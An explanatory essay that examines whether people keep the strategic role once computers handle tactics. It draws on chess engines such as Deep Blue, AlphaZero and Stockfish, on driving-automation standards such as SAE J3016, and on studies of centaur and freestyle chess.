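# Can computers match human strategic judgement in games and in racing and rally driving?

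## What do strategy and tactics mean in a game and at the wheel?

The delegation claim is that people keep the strategic role once machines take over tactical execution. The idea owes much to chess. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and by 2010 a $50 program on a home computer could beat most grandmasters. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described one response, a form of chess in which each player consults a computer during the game. The computer catches errors of calculation, so the players can "concentrate on strategic planning". The same division of labour is appealing in other activities, including driving.

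Chess makes a good test of the claim because the rules never change, both players see the whole board and the result shows who played better. Racing and rallying also produce a result, a time or a finishing position, but the driver sees only part of the road, the grip varies, other drivers do unexpected things and a mistake can kill someone. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) compares motorsport with chess and concludes that driverless racing cars have reached technical performance comparable to people's, while "racecraft, strategy and safety" remain substantial challenges. Racecraft is skill in attacking, defending and sharing the track with other cars. This conclusion sounds like the delegation claim applied to racing, but it may not be the same claim, because chess players, race teams and vehicle engineers use "strategy" and "tactics" differently.

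### Tactics and strategy in chess

A tactic in chess is a short forced sequence that a player can calculate to the end. A simple example is a fork in which a white knight attacks the black king and a black rook at once, and no black piece can capture the knight. Black must respond to the threat to the king, and a knight's attack can't be blocked, so the king has to move. Wherever the king goes, the knight takes the rook on the next turn. The sequence lasts two moves, and a player can check every possible reply.

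Strategy in chess covers choices that shape a long stretch of play. Suppose Black has a pawn whose neighbouring pawns are gone. No other pawn can protect it, so it depends on the larger pieces for its defence, and the weakness will probably last because pawns cannot move backwards. White cannot force the win of this pawn, but can exchange some of the pieces that guard it, aim the rooks at it and restrict Black's other pieces. This may or may not decide the game thirty moves later. Nobody at the board can calculate that far, so the decision to play against the pawn rests on judgement.

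An engine, a program that chooses moves in a board game, handles both cases by combining search and evaluation. Search means working through the available moves, the replies and the replies to those replies, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Evaluation is the number the program gives a position for how good it is for one side; as Kasparov describes it, the computer turns every piece and every positional factor into a value. The search horizon is the point where the program stops looking ahead and relies on its evaluation. The fork lies well inside the horizon, so the engine finds by search that it wins the rook. Most of the weak pawn's consequences lie beyond the horizon and affect the engine's choice only through a small adjustment to the evaluation.

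The border between tactics and strategy in chess therefore depends on how far ahead the player can calculate. Kasparov recalls seeing a winning position fifteen moves ahead in a 1999 game, which he calls unusual. If a player could do that in every position, much of what people call strategy would become calculation. This has already happened in draughts, which Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, solved with a program that no opponent can beat. Chess is far too large for that. Kasparov puts the number of legal positions at 10⁴⁰ and possible games at 10¹²⁰, so even the fastest engine has to judge positions that it cannot play out to the end.

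### Michon's levels and the dynamic driving task

Research on driving arrived at a similar vocabulary from another direction. John Michon, a Dutch psychologist, had studied road users since the early 1960s; Michon, in *Selected Writings*, recalls looking for one coherent model that would cover the various skills of driving. Michon's scheme of 1985 divides the task into three levels:

- **Strategic:** planning the journey, including whether to go, when, by what means and along which route.
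- **Manoeuvring:** dealing with the traffic of the moment, for instance by overtaking, turning at a junction or accepting a gap.
- **Control:** the nearly automatic actions that make up a manoeuvre, such as small corrections to the steering.

The levels differ in time scale as well as content. Control works over milliseconds and manoeuvring over seconds, according to BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary.

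Michon's scheme now underlies the most widely used classification of automated vehicles, the standard J3016, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The standard's current text, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, uses "tactical" for Michon's manoeuvring level and "operational" for his control level. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as all the tactical and operational functions needed, moment by moment, to drive a vehicle in traffic. Steering, accelerating and braking are operational, planning and signalling a manoeuvre are tactical, and watching the road and responding to what appears there are both. The definition leaves out strategic functions, such as scheduling a trip and choosing its destination and waypoints.

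At Levels 1 and 2, the system handles steering, speed or both while a person supervises. From Level 3 upwards, it performs the entire dynamic driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 only under the conditions its makers designed it for. No level requires the car to decide where to go, so a vehicle can reach "full driving automation" without making any strategic decisions in Michon's sense.

This engineering standard resembles the delegation claim, but the resemblance is partly superficial. SAE International leaves strategic functions out because it regards them as the user's to determine, even where navigation software already does part of the work. It also allows that a ride-hailing or delivery fleet may automate the timing, the route and even the destination, within purposes that the fleet's dispatcher has set. The exclusion is based on who is in charge of the trip, not on measurements of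 whether people or computers plan trips better.

Regulators also separate strategic functions from the driving task. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, describes the definition of the task, which excludes strategic functions, as the "current consensus". Under draft global rules that a United Nations working party approved in January 2026, an active automated driving system performs all the tactical and operational functions, and must do so at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN's vehicle standards forum then adopted global rules for such systems in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A new edition of the standard, SAE International's *SAE J3016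 (SEP2026)* (2026), rewords the short descriptions of the levels but still bases them on the dynamic driving task.

### Why "tactical" does not carry over from chess to driving

SAE International cautions that its three terms may have other meanings in other contexts, and chess is an example. A chess tactic is called that because a player can calculate it to a certain result, whereas a driving tactic is called that because it concerns the next manoeuvre and takes a few seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) includes deciding whether to overtake or change lanes and choosing a proper speed under "tactical function".

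A driver overtaking on a two-lane road has to estimate the speed of an oncoming car, guess whether the car in front will hold its pace, and allow for a wet patch that may be slippery. No choice is forced, and further calculation will not make the outcome certain, so a chess player would call the decision a judgement. On a circuit the decision is even harder, because a driver who avoids all risk will lose races. Amaritei and colleagues point out that work on risk in ordinary road driving tries to minimise it, whereas racing requires weighing the danger of a collision now against the chance of a good finish later.

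The success of chess engines at tactics is weak evidence about how well computers can handle tactics at the wheel, because the two skills have little in common beyond the name.

Race teams use "strategy" in another sense, to mean decisions about tyres, pit stops, pace and risk over a whole race or rally. These decisions fit poorly at SAE International's tactical level, because they cover a much longer period than a manoeuvre. They do not fit much better at its strategic level, because the organisers have already decided where and when the cars will go.

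### Three senses of strategy

In all these usages, strategy shapes a long stretch of play or driving. But that description covers three kinds of choice, which call for different abilities.

**Long-range planning** means working towards a fixed aim over many steps. It is hard because there are many steps and their consequences appear late.

**Choice under uncertainty** means choosing well when something that matters is unknown or the outcome depends on opponents whose intentions are hidden. Chess has opponents too, but it is a game of perfect information, meaning that both sides know everything about the current position. In a game of hidden information, such as poker, each player knows things that the others do not. A good poker player therefore has to reason about what the others might hold and what they can infer from a bet.

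**Choice of aim** means deciding what to try to achieve. Games with fixed rules largely settle this question, because the rules define what counts as winning and what each player may do. Drivers on the road have no equivalent set of rules.

Five decisions show how the senses divide, and that the same act can change category with the reason behind it.

A *pawn sacrifice* is usually strategic. The player gives up a pawn for active pieces or an exposed enemy king, and expects to benefit many moves later. If the player can calculate a forced sequence that wins back more than the pawn, the sacrifice is a tactic.

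In a *poker bluff*, a player bets heavily on a poor hand, hoping that an opponent with a better one will fold. This is a choice under uncertainty, and it works only because the cards are hidden. Kasparov says that a machine can easily calculate the odds of every hand, and then asks what it should make of an opponent who bets large with poor odds.

A driver who makes a *pit stop* for fresh tyres loses time at once but drives the following laps faster. With no rivals and steady weather, choosing when to stop would be long-range planning, close to arithmetic. In a real race, the choice also depends on when the others stop, whether it rains and whether an accident slows the field, so much of the decision is choice under uncertainty.

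*Slowing for a blind crest* is also a choice under uncertainty, but without an opponent. The driver cannot see the road beyond the top, and a rally crew can rely only on its pace notes, the description of the road that the co-driver reads aloud. Each decision is tactical by SAE International's definition because it sets the speed for the next few seconds. Deciding how much margin to leave at every blind crest over a whole rally is strategic.

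*Withdrawing from a rally* is the hardest decision to classify. A crew that retires a damaged car to save it for the next event is still planning for a fixed aim, a championship, but one that retires because the road has become too dangerous is choosing its aim by putting safety above the result.

The distinction also matters for how programs learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In self-play, the program practises against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. With either method, a program can learn to plan far ahead and choose under uncertainty without anyone writing the plans down. Amaritei and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as a natural approach to the overtaking problem because it weighs the value of an immediate action against possible later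 rewards.

However, a person has to choose the reward before training begins. This is easy for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss none. For a racing car, an engineer has to decide how many places gained would justify a given risk of a crash, which is a choice about what to aim for.

### The premises of the delegation claim

With these meanings apart, the delegation claim can be set out as an argument:

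1. Execution and strategy can be separated, so that one party can do the first and another the second.
2. Machines are good at execution.
3. People remain better than machines at strategy.

Therefore, people should keep the strategic role and leave execution to machines.

Each premise can fail independently of the others. Separation is the easiest to take for granted. In chess, a plan to attack a weak pawn is worthless if it allows a fork along the way, so the planner needs the results of the calculation. On a rally stage, how much risk makes sense depends on how much grip the tyres have, and whoever is controlling the car learns this first. These examples don't rule out a division of labour, but they suggest that it needs a lot of communication between the two roles, and at racing speed there may be no time for that.

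The premise about execution covers different abilities in games and in driving. In chess, execution means calculation, and Deep Blue was already examining 200 million positions a second in 1997. In driving, it means seeing the road, predicting what other drivers will do and controlling a car near its handling limit, the hardest it can brake, turn or accelerate before its tyres slide. A machine might be excellent at controlling the car and still fail in thick dust because it could not see the road.

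The premise about strategy compares people with machines, so whether it is true can change as machines improve, and it can be true for one sense of strategy but not another. For long-range planning and choice under uncertainty, the comparison can at least be tested by fixing the aim, letting both sides play or drive, and looking at the results. Choice of aim is hard to test this way because saying that a person chose a better aim than a machine requires a standard for judging aims, and scores and lap times measure success only once an aim has been set. If people keep that choice, the reason may have little to do with skill. It may be the reason SAE International gives for leaving the destination to the user, which is that the decision belongs to the person whose trip it is.

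## How does a chess or Go program arrive at a long-term plan?

Strategy in chess and Go is long-range planning, because a choice may help only thirty or a hundred moves later, much further ahead than a program can search. Deep Blue dealt with this by searching an enormous number of positions and scoring them with an evaluation that people had written. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, searches far fewer positions and scores them with an evaluation it learned by playing against itself.

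### Deep Blue's search and hand-built evaluation

Deep Blue scored the furthest positions it searched and carried the scores back to the current position. It took the highest score available on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. Suppose White can choose between a rook attack and a quiet king move. The rook attack allows one reply that leaves White three pawns ahead (+3) and another that leaves White a pawn behind (−1). Black will pick the second reply, so the attack is worth −1. If the worst reply to the king move leaves White at +0.2, White should move the king.

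A shortcut called alpha–beta search saves much of this work. Once the program has scored the king move at +0.2, it can stop examining the rook attack as soon as it finds the −1 reply, because no further reply can make the attack better for White.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so each extra half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the number of positions to search by 30. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could look about seven half-moves ahead in three minutes if it checked every legal move. Alpha–beta search can at best double that depth, and Deep Blue followed some forcing lines further. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

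Even at its speed, Deep Blue depended on its evaluation of positions for slow plans. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual evaluation method, using the 2016 version of the open-source engine Stockfish as its example and noting that Deep Blue was built very similarly. Programmers list features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and give each a weight. The program then adds up the results. With invented weights, a position in which White has an extra pawn (+1.0), an exposed king (−0.6) and a well-placed knight (+0.2) scores +0.6.

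Deep Blue's designers aimed, among other things, to put every evaluation term from chess books onto the chip and to add terms for every known weakness of computers, according to their slides for the Hot Chips conference. Deep Blue's long-range planning therefore relied partly on human knowledge. People had learned over generations that certain pawns become targets, and the designers turned such knowledge into numbers before the match began.

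A sum of this kind is reliable only in quiet positions. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken a defended rook, the evaluation counts the rook as won but leaves out the recapture of the queen. Engines therefore play out captures and checks before they evaluate, a technique called quiescence search. This corrects tactical errors at the point where the search stops, but it does not help the engine find slow plans.

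### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Hand-written rules for evaluating positions never worked well in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb, and programs had to learn from game records or self-play.

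DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas that a computer tunes on examples. Google DeepMind describes them as a "policy network" that selects the next move and a "value network" that predicts the winner. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing different versions of itself. AlphaZero learned without human games and used one network for both jobs. DeepMind trained a separate copy of the same design for each of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

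For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A tree search uses these outputs in repeated passes, called simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network estimates the result there, and the program uses this estimate to update the average value of every move along the path. The estimate's sign flips at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other (*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, 2020).

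At every position along the way, the program follows the move with the highest score under this rule, which *Chess AI* (2021) sets out in full:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

- **a** is the move under consideration.
- **Q(a)** is the average estimated result of the simulations that have gone through that move.
- **P(a)** is the probability that the network gave the move at first sight.
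- **N** is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position.
- **n(a)** is the number of times it has tried this particular move.
- **c** sets how much weight exploration gets. It grows slowly as the search goes on.

The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has hardly explored, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. With invented numbers, take c = 2 and a position from which the search has tried 100 moves, so that √N = 10:

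| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | 0.20 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Quiet rook move | 0.10 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Sacrifice the queen | −0.30 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Taking the pawn has the best average, but the search follows the rook move next because it has tried that move much less often. If this simulation ends in a position that the network rates at +0.58, the rook move's average rises from 0.10 to 0.13, and its count goes up to 16. If its average had stayed at 0.10, the search would have tried it nine times in a row and then gone back to the pawn capture. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

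### How one number comes to hold the long term

AlphaZero's network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), describe how it improves. The program plays itself, choosing each move by search, and scores the finished game as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

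(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large network weights

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term is the estimate's squared error. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. In the second term, p is the network's move probabilities and π is the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. This term is smallest when the two agree. The network learns to predict immediately what the search needed many simulations to find, and the next search starts from better predictions. Training for chess took about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games.

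The program takes the distant future into account through its value estimate. Each training position is labelled with the final result of its game, whether the game ended five moves later or eighty. Suppose that 1,000 training positions contain a certain kind of weak pawn, and that the side with the pawn won 150 of those games, drew 500 and lost 350. Counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the average result is −0.2. If the positions are otherwise alike, the network will learn to give them roughly that value, although the value does not show how the pawn is eventually lost. A search that stops ten moves ahead can then use information about what tends to happen fifty moves ahead.

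The estimate reflects games that AlphaZero played against itself, so a plan that rarely arises in those games has little effect on it. The estimate can also be wrong for an exceptional position that resembles many ordinary ones.

### What the learned programs achieved

In its first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. chess24 reported that critics thought Stockfish had too little memory and couldn't manage its own time because each move was fixed at one minute. In the fuller test that Silver and colleagues published a year later, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its 2016 championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, scoring about 57%. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

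In several of these games AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who analysed thousands of its games, said in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *AlphaZero* (2018) that traditional engines "can drift when faced with positions with no concrete and calculable solution". He thought AlphaZero was at its best in such positions. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the difference in design between AlphaZero and traditional engines.

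The best-known example of long-range planning by a program is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, in March 2016. AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at roughly one in ten thousand, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

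The selection rule may explain how a program can find a move to which its policy network gives such a low probability. With c = 2 and a probability of 0.0001, the bonus for an untried move is negligible at first, but it reaches 0.2 after a million tries of other moves. Once the search has tried the move a few times, high value estimates can lead it to keep exploring the move. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, calls the move a display of "incredible foresight". But AlphaGo could have chosen it without foreseeing the position a hundred moves later, if its value network had learned that stones in such places tend to become useful.

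### Chess without search, and engines in 2026

If a learned evaluation accounts for long-term consequences, a program should be able to play well with hardly any search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second, which produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a network to predict these estimates. The network plays by scoring every legal move and picking the best, without examining any replies.

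The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between engines with and without search. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

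| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16 | none | 2935 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. The programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so Ruoss and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. But comparing each engine with and without search is informative. With only 400 simulations a move, search adds 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. The learned evaluation is therefore strong on its own, and search still adds a lot.

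Stockfish now combines the two approaches. In August 2020 its developers added a small network which, according to Stockfish's blog, supplies the value that the alpha–beta search uses. The network is "efficiently updatable" because one move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update most of its earlier calculations instead of starting again. Stockfish can therefore still search very fast while using a learned evaluation for the positions where its search stops. A collaboration with the Leela team improved the network further, and Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than a top engine of 2016.

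AlphaZero's match result is therefore out of date, and it doesn't prove that a learned evaluation was the only way to make engines stronger. AlphaZero's 57% score corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, whereas Stockfish 11, the last version with only a hand-built evaluation, was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero beat. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a leading rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on 19 April 2026. The Stockfish team has since released Stockfish 19, which gained up to 44 points over its predecessor in the team's tests. These ratings come from games between engines, so they are not directly comparable with human ratings.

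Networks have also improved at playing without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela network plays at grandmaster level using only the move it ranks first in each position.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Strong play alone does not show what AlphaZero's network has learned. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in the network's internal numbers. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each, such as king safety or whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they then checked whether a weighted sum of these internal numbers could predict its value in new positions.

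AlphaZero developed many of the concepts human chess players use, although it had never seen a human game. It also learned them in a familiar order. Material came first, and mobility and king safety gained substantial weight in the value estimate only after about 32,000 training steps. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess manuals. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He found that the version at 32,000 steps underestimated long-term sacrifices by the version at 64,000, while the version at 128,000 could sometimes accept such sacrifices, defend and win.

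This method can detect only concepts that people already have, and it can show that the network contains information about a concept but not that the network uses it. Separate training runs produced versions of AlphaZero that tended to play different replies to the same well-known opening, so self-play can lead to more than one strategy.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not have. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from its search tree. They looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the whole line.

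Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only ideas that could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the idea, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept only ideas that were easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

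In one position, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage test. They solved puzzles based on three or four ideas each, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and tackled new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. Their scores rose as follows:

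- from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12
- from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12
- from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12
- from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas tested, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four players received the teaching, so there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and accept that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the teaching may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. Still, some of the best players in the world missed most of these plans at first and found more of them after seeing AlphaZero's examples. This is hard to reconcile with the view that machines supply only tactics.

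### Is this only calculation?

Everything a computer does is in one sense arithmetic, so calling AlphaZero's play arithmetic rather than strategy doesn't show how well computers plan. Chess players use "calculation" more narrowly, to mean working a line out to a definite result. AlphaZero does plenty of that, but its lines usually end in positions that nobody could play out to the end, and its network then has to evaluate them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the same study, prints part of AlphaZero's analysis of the queen retreat. The analysis stops after eight moves by White, without finding a forced win, and rates White's position as better.

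Networks that play without search make the sceptic's case even harder to defend, though they do not settle the question. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to approximate the results of Stockfish's searches, which means that much of the calculation took place before the game. A network may also do some looking ahead internally. McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's network takes account of threats to give checkmate on the next move. But human judgement also draws on earlier calculation, by the player and by chess writers, and nobody takes this as proof that a grandmaster has no strategy.

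A better objection is that strategy requires a plan as well as good moves. A human player might decide to regroup on the queenside and then advance a pawn, and could explain this plan to a teammate. AlphaZero produces no such explanation. It selects a move, then searches again after the opponent replies, and it need not follow the line it found earlier. If an explicit plan is essential to strategy, AlphaZero does not have a strategy in the full sense.

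The work on concepts weakens this objection somewhat. Schut and colleagues define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts, and their method finds internal features that favour one whole line of play over another. In the earlier version of the study, they also strengthened known concepts inside the network, and AlphaZero's moves then fit those concepts better, which suggests that such features can influence its play. These results do not show that the program could explain a plan.

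The delegation claim is about who is better at strategy, so in a game the results count for more than the explanation. A player who explains a good plan but loses has not shown better strategy. An explicit plan matters more when people have to check it or carry out part of it themselves.

### Where long plans still go wrong

Judging a program by its moves also means counting its failures, and the clearest ones involve fortresses. In a fortress, the weaker side cannot win but the stronger side cannot break through. For example, a rook that shuttles between two squares guarded by a pawn can sometimes hold off a queen and king forever. A queen is usually counted as nine points and a rook and pawn as six, so a simple evaluation gives the stronger side +3 even though the position is a draw.

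Deeper search hardly helps. Every line the engine searches still ends at about +3, because neither side loses material. The fifty-move rule makes the game a draw only after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move. A person who sees that the king has no way in can stop calculating at once. An engine may give up a real advantage by exchanging pieces to reach this "winning" position.

Learned evaluation can fix some of these errors. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network finding the only move that holds a fortress and correctly judging the position a draw. This is a single hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often such networks get fortresses right.

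Search also struggles with plans that look worse before they look better. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) analyses an artificial game with a chain of 20 steps. Stopping early earns a good reward, stopping later earns less, and reaching the last step earns the most. If the network gives no guidance on whether to stop or continue, AlphaZero's selection rule can need more than 10²⁰⁰ tries to find the best reward. Real chess positions are seldom this misleading, and a trained network usually gives some guidance, but the result shows how heavily the search depends on it.

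An opponent may be able to exploit the hints when they are wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, Jon Edwards looked for positions that engines misjudge. Researchers have also found flaws in strong Go programs that an opponent can deliberately exploit.

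## Did people keep the strategy in chess once computers did the calculating?

An engine can plan far ahead without help, but it might plan better with a person to guide it. A centaur team is a person and one or more engines playing as one side. Case's *How To Become A Centaur* gives the usual argument for such teams: grandmasters are good at long-term strategy and poor at looking through millions of moves, engines are the reverse, so the two together can beat either alone. This is the delegation claim applied to long-range planning. Chess players have tested it since 1998, first in a match, then in open tournaments, and now in correspondence chess, where engines are legal and players can take days over a move.

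### The 1998 match in León

Kasparov thought people and computers should play as partners, since each seemed strong where the other was weak. In 1998 he played such a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster who later topped the world rankings. Each player had a PC with a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

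That explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the idea that strategy decides the game once computers handle the tactics. If the computers had left strategy to the players, the better strategist should have won. Perhaps the two were about equally good at strategy, or perhaps the computers helped with more than calculation. The match was also very short. A player with a 65% chance of winning each game, with no draws, will still fail to win a six-game match about 35% of the time. Kasparov also recalls that with the clock running, neither player had much time to consult the computer.

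The match couldn't show whether a person adds anything to an engine, because each side had a person and an engine. To test this, a person with an engine would have to play against an engine alone.

### Freestyle chess and the two amateurs

The website Playchess made this comparison possible in 2005 by holding a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any mixture of people and computers. According to Kasparov, the mixed teams dominated even the strongest engines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Kasparov attributed the teams' success to combining human strategic guidance with the computer's tactical sharpness, an explanation very close to the delegation claim.

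The tournament's result doesn't fit that explanation well. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered, each with several computers, but two American amateurs with three computers won. The grandmasters understood chess much better, so they should have had the advantage if human strategy had been decisive. Kasparov attributes the amateurs' success to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

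A good process is a real human contribution, but a different one from what the delegation claim describes. Someone who notices that two engines disagree and gives them another ten minutes on that position is managing a search. This takes judgement about engines more than a plan for the game, and there is no obvious reason why a program couldn't learn to do it. The lesson also rests mainly on the result of one tournament, which several teams must have had a fair chance of winning.

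### Were the freestyle teams better than engines?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined far more games in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, his 2013 reworking of a 2010 study. His data cover eight big freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008, plus engine tournaments, correspondence championships and the León events. Each data point is one side's performance in an event, over at least 100 moves. Freestyle teams supplied 850 of the 4,374 points.

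Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse the games to a depth of 19 half-moves and used three measures of quality:

- **Move-matching** is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- **Raw average error** is how much worse the chosen moves were than Stockfish's choice, by Stockfish's own evaluation. If the best move is worth +0.50 and the player chooses one worth +0.30, the error is 0.20.
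- **Scaled average error** gives less weight to errors in lopsided positions. People make much larger raw errors when one side is already ahead, and engines show the same tendency slightly less.

Both error measures leave out positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.

Regan's main comparison was between the 850 freestyle performances and 849 engine performances from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. On move-matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, they took just under half.

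These results can both be true because the matching score counts how often a side agrees with Stockfish, while the average error also depends on how much it loses when it disagrees. Suppose one side matches Stockfish on 70% of its moves and loses 0.30 on each of the others, while another matches on only 60% but loses just 0.10 on each of the others. The first has the better matching score, but its average error is 0.09 against the second side's 0.04. So the freestyle teams may have agreed with the engine more often but lost more when they departed from it. That would count against human judgement if Stockfish was right about those moves, but the data can't show whether it was.

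Thinking time may also have played a part. The engines' best error scores came from long matches run by a testing group called CEGT, which allowed an average of three minutes a move for the first 40 moves. The freestyle time limits allowed an average of 1¾ to 2¾ minutes a move over 40 moves.

Regan acknowledges several biases. The 2010 version evaluated moves with the engine Rybka 3, which could have made the freestyle teams look better than they were because many had relied on earlier versions of Rybka. Using Stockfish 4 reduced this problem because only an ancestor of it existed when the teams were playing. The wider data set also includes five more years of engine tournaments, which is unfair to the freestyle teams because engines improved over that time. The evaluating engine rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. Regan argues that it can still detect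 differences in overall quality, just as a net with wide holes can be used to compare the density of particles in two bodies of water.

Using Stockfish as the judge is a more serious problem for the delegation claim. Stockfish may score a plan as a small mistake if the benefits come later than it can search. The study can show that freestyle teams played accurately by an engine's standards, but if people were supplying better long-range plans, its measures could easily have missed this or even counted it against them.

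### Cowen's optimism and Branwen's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, took freestyle chess as a guide to the future of work in his book *Average Is Over*. He thought the people who did well would be those who knew how to work with the machine, and that expertise could even get in the way. The company Optum, discussing the book on its website, quotes the example of the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who had boasted that his brain was better than the chess engine Rybka on six days out of seven. Nakamura did not do especially well at freestyle, which Cowen put down to his trusting the machines too little.

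In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), Cowen asked Kasparov whether a person with a set of programs could still beat the strongest single engine. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov said. Cowen described the person as asking several engines for their best move, comparing the answers and exploring some lines more deeply. He asked whether Rybka, running on a cluster of computers, would really lose many games to that. Kasparov thought it would if the operator was good enough. He added that a good operator need not be a very strong player, and that he was not a good operator himself.

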